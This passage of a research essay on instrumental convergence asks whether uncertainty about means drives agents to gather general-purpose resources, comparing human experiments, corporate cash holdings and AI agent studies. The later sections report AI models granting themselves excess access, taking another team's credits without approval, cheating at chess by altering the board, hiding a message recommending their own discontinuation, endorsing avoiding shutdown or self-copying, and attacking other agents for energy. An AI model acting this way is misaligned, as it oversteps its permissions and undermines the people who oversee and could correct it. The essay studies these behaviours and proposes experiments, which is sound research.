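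So greater uncertainty about means can make most agents prefer the same general-purpose resource to their best specific means, even as fewer of them seek it. To predict what they will do, an observer has to know how hard the resource is to get and what they could turn it into.

If an agent had the technology to use energy and computing power for almost anything, they could serve more goals than money does, since the agent wouldn't need anyone to trade with. But an agent that advanced would probably also know more about which means work. It might still be uncertain about some things, such as which of a thousand molecules will cure a disease, and computing power might help it find out. For many other goals, it would want energy because more energy would let it do more, which is the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave.

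## Do people and AI systems hold on to options and resources when they are unsure what will work?

In the model of the well, a council chooses whichever plan gives it the best chance of water. Real people, firms and AI systems may choose less carefully, keeping options they don't need or spending money they should have saved. To test how uncertainty about means affects them, a researcher would have to vary how sure they are of what will work while keeping their goal the same. No published study seems to do exactly this with a general-purpose resource, though one experiment on people comes fairly close.

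### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a different room. Each click inside a room paid a few cents, and the amount varied at random. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. Players had 50 or 100 clicks and kept what they earned.

For some players, all three doors stayed available. For others, each click shrank the two doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of their original width. A door disappeared when its width reached zero, but clicking on it before then restored it to full size.

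| Experiment | Average switches, doors stay | Average switches, doors shrink |
|---|---|---|
| First: players don't know the payoffs | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Third: players have practised for 100 clicks | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| Fourth: one room pays more than the others | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Fourth: players can reopen a lost door for free | (no such group) | 10.4 |

In the first experiment, every room paid an average of 3¢ a click, so players would have done best to choose one and stay there. Compared with that plan, they earned 14% less when the doors shrank and 8% less when they didn't. As Shin and Ariely acknowledge, the lower earnings don't prove that anyone made a mistake. Players had to visit the rooms to learn what they paid, and saving a door that might lead to the best room could be a sensible hedge.

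The second experiment reduced uncertainty by letting some players practise for 50 unpaid clicks and telling others that all three rooms had the same average payoff. Both switched less than players who got neither, as we would expect if people keep options open partly because they don't know what will work. But players still switched more when the doors were shrinking than when they weren't, and the researchers found no sign that information reduced this difference. With only about 17 players in each of the six groups, they could have missed a modest reduction.

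A player who knows that all the rooms have the same average payoff can't expect to earn more by saving a door. Some players left their room, clicked once in another and came straight back, which used three clicks to see one new payoff. This was rare, but players with shrinking doors did it about five times as often as the others.

Shin and Ariely's fourth experiment is the best evidence that people overvalue options. In one condition, players could bring back a lost door and enter its room with a single free click. They had nothing to gain by keeping a door from disappearing, so they should have switched rooms about as often as players whose doors stayed open, but they switched 10.4 times compared with 6.1. The extra switches cost them about 15¢ out of a possible $3.50. Charging 6¢ or 30¢ to reopen a door made no clear difference, although someone who was hedging rationally would try harder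 to save a door that was expensive to reopen. Shin and Ariely conclude that the players disliked losing options more than they valued flexibility.

The third experiment is less convincing. Some players had to pay 3¢ for each switch in addition to losing a click, and they still switched more when the doors shrank. Shin and Ariely say the fee doubled the cost of switching. But they list an average payoff of 10¢ a click for this experiment, which would mean the fee raised the cost by only 30%.

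The clicks in this game are a general-purpose resource, because a player can use them in any room, while each door is a specific means of earning money. The players spent clicks to preserve doors that they mostly didn't need. So people who overvalue options won't necessarily build up large reserves, and may even use them up to keep too many projects going.

### Why firms hold cash

Firms hold large reserves of cash, a general-purpose resource. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, found that the average ratio of cash to assets at US industrial firms more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. By the end of that period, the average firm could have paid off all its debts with its cash.

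Bates and colleagues give several reasons for the increase in firms' cash holdings. Cash flows became riskier, so firms had more need for a reserve in case income fell short. Firms also held less inventory, were owed less by their customers, and spent more on research and development. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that the increase was concentrated among firms that pay no dividends.

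Later work complicates this explanation. Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2012), in *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle*, compared firms' cash with what similar firms would have held in the late 1990s. After the financial crisis, US firms' cash exceeded that level by an average of 1.86% of their assets. But only multinational firms had built up extra cash during the 2000s. If greater uncertainty across the economy were the cause, domestic firms should presumably have built it up too.

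Uncertain cash flow is also a poor proxy for uncertainty about means. A bakery may keep cash to cover wages because its customers might pay late, even though its owner knows exactly how to make and sell bread.

Research spending is a better indicator of uncertainty about means, since a drug company testing several compounds doesn't know which will work. But it would need cash even if it knew, because it has to pay its scientists for years before it can sell anything. The smaller stocks of goods are also hard to interpret. A shop that holds cash instead of stock has exchanged a specific resource for a general one, but perhaps only because its suppliers now deliver faster. The cash studies follow real firms as their businesses change, so they can't hold a firm's goal fixed and vary only what it knows about its means.

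### AI agents that could take more than they need

Early experiments on power in AI used simulated agents in small mazes. An agent had more power at a junction than at a dead end. But the calculation averaged over goals the agent might have, so it measured an observer's uncertainty about those goals. In more recent experiments, researchers give language models control of a computer and record what the models do.

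In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models do routine maintenance on an isolated Linux computer. For example, a model might have to create an account that could only read certain files. If it also gave itself permanent administrator access, the researchers counted that as power-seeking, along with hoarding resources, hiding its actions or resisting shutdown. Other language models judged the records, and the researchers used human ratings to correct for the judges' errors.

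Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5% for each model. Some runs included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. To check the method, the researchers also explicitly told models to seek power, and the judges detected the power-seeking every time.

The tasks always had a harmless solution, and Azarm and colleagues didn't vary how hard it was to tell which method would work. Their definition would also be awkward to use in a study that did, because they count whatever an agent acquires beyond the minimum its task requires. A council looking for water, with four possible sites and no survey, may sensibly raise money for four digs and then find water with the first. If the minimum is judged by what the council turned out to need, the money for the other three digs counts as excess.

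Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to changing an agent's means while keeping its goal the same. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could cut usage and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. The instructions stated the task but didn't mention the shortcut.

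The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Each condition below had 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
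| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

The models were much more likely to take a shortcut when the official procedure was blocked, but instructions stressing that success was critical did not have this effect. This suggests that they respond to which methods will work. It doesn't show that they respond to uncertainty, because they started with the same information whether or not the procedure was blocked. Most models that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first.

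Models that took a shortcut did not always build up a reserve. In one run, GLM-5.1 found that it was 500 credits short and transferred exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked procedure but reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution against generalising from these short, simulated tasks to real deployments.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes a similar pattern in chess. Language models playing a very strong chess program sometimes cheated by altering the board, especially when told that normal play couldn't win. Here too, the models learned that one means would fail, and they had nothing useful to save.

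Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute ran 23 models through 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, *Propensity Inference*, 2026). They varied 12 features of the scenarios, including whether the action would achieve its purpose. This feature was not among the four with the largest effects, which were a stated goal, a conflict between the model's goal and people's, instructions not to misbehave, and instructions about acting independently.

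### When the prompt supplies the motive

The importance of a stated goal makes these experiments hard to interpret. If a model gathers resources because its instructions encourage it to, we learn little about whether it would do so just because it was unsure what would work.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. One short addition to the prompt encouraged the model, Qwen3-30B Instruct, to keep control of the resources it needed and avoid interruptions. Another instructed it to be transparent and accept being overruled. The model proposed or endorsed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself in 82% of its answers with the first addition and 3% with the second. The experiment did not compare either addition with the original prompt, and it tested written answers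 rather than actions.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents no goal in most of the experiments in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* The agents lived on a grid, used up energy as they moved, and died when it ran out. In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the Claude models never attacked and sometimes shared their energy.

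Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. All the rates are multiples of a sixth, so there were probably only six trials per condition. The standard instructions also included the option of killing other agents for their energy, which may have suggested the idea. Masumori and Ikegami varied how scarce energy was but never left its use uncertain. The agents also had no assigned goal, so the test could not hold a goal fixed while varying the means.

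An AI agent that doesn't build up resources may still have a tendency to seek them but manage them badly, for example by failing to predict that it will need a reserve. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), language models ran the finances of a simulated company under uncertainty. The company survived to the end in only 16% of trials, and 5 of the 11 models never kept it going that long. Human experts always did, and they scored nearly twice as high as the best model.

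### An experiment that would test the argument

Suppose a participant has to open a box by tomorrow evening to win a prize. Exactly one of several keys fits, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The participant has one coin, which will buy any one key today or tomorrow, but there is only a 0.4 chance that the shop will be open tomorrow. Nobody can try a key in the box until the shop has closed for good, and an unspent coin is worthless.

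The researcher varies the number of keys and whether a locksmith reveals which one fits before today's purchase, tomorrow morning, or not at all. The goal and the coin stay the same. The predictions below come from the model of commitment and waiting, which this setup follows with a conversion rate of 0.4. The numbers in brackets are the chances of winning if the participant buys today and if the participant keeps the coin.

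| Possible keys | Locksmith comes today | Locksmith comes tomorrow | No locksmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy (1, 0.4) | Buy (1, 0.4) | Buy (1, 0.4) |
| 2 | Buy (1, 0.4) | Buy (0.5, 0.4) | Buy (0.5, 0.2) |
| 4 | Buy (1, 0.4) | Keep (0.25, 0.4) | Buy (0.25, 0.1) |
| 8 | Buy (1, 0.4) | Keep (0.125, 0.4) | Buy (0.125, 0.05) |

The participant should keep the coin in only two of the twelve conditions. A participant who also keeps it when no locksmith is coming overvalues the option, as did the players who saved doors they could reopen for free. One who always buys today ignores what the locksmith will reveal.

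To test whether uncertainty makes participants want more resources, the researcher could offer a second coin today and find out how much they would give up for it. According to the model, the second coin increases the chance of winning by these amounts:

| Possible keys | Locksmith comes today | Locksmith comes tomorrow | No locksmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
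| 8 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

With four keys and a locksmith coming tomorrow, for example, a participant with two coins should buy one key today and keep the other coin. This gives a $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.55$ chance of winning, compared with 0.4 for a participant with one coin.

Unless the locksmith comes today, another coin becomes valuable when there are two possible keys instead of one, then loses value as more keys are added. If participants instead paid more for the coin as the number of keys rose beyond two, uncertainty would be increasing their desire for resources more than the model justifies.

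The same design would work for an AI agent that had to open an encrypted file and could spend credits on one of several decryption tools. The researcher should word the goal the same way every time and leave reserves, survival and shutdown out of the instructions. The researcher should also ask the agent how likely each tool is to work, since an agent that misunderstands the odds may keep its credits for the wrong reason.

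The researcher should also settle the design before seeing how agents behave. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they changed the scenarios until a model misbehaved. They warn that if researchers adjust a scenario in this way and then remove one feature, misbehaviour will probably fall even if that feature had nothing to do with it. They reduced this risk by testing their changes on randomly chosen models and versions of the scenarios.

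Repeating the experiment with other prizes would show whether agents with different goals come to want the same resource. Some prizes should require keys from a shop that doesn't take the coin. The model predicts that agents seeking those prizes would give up nothing for a second coin, however uncertain they were about the keys.
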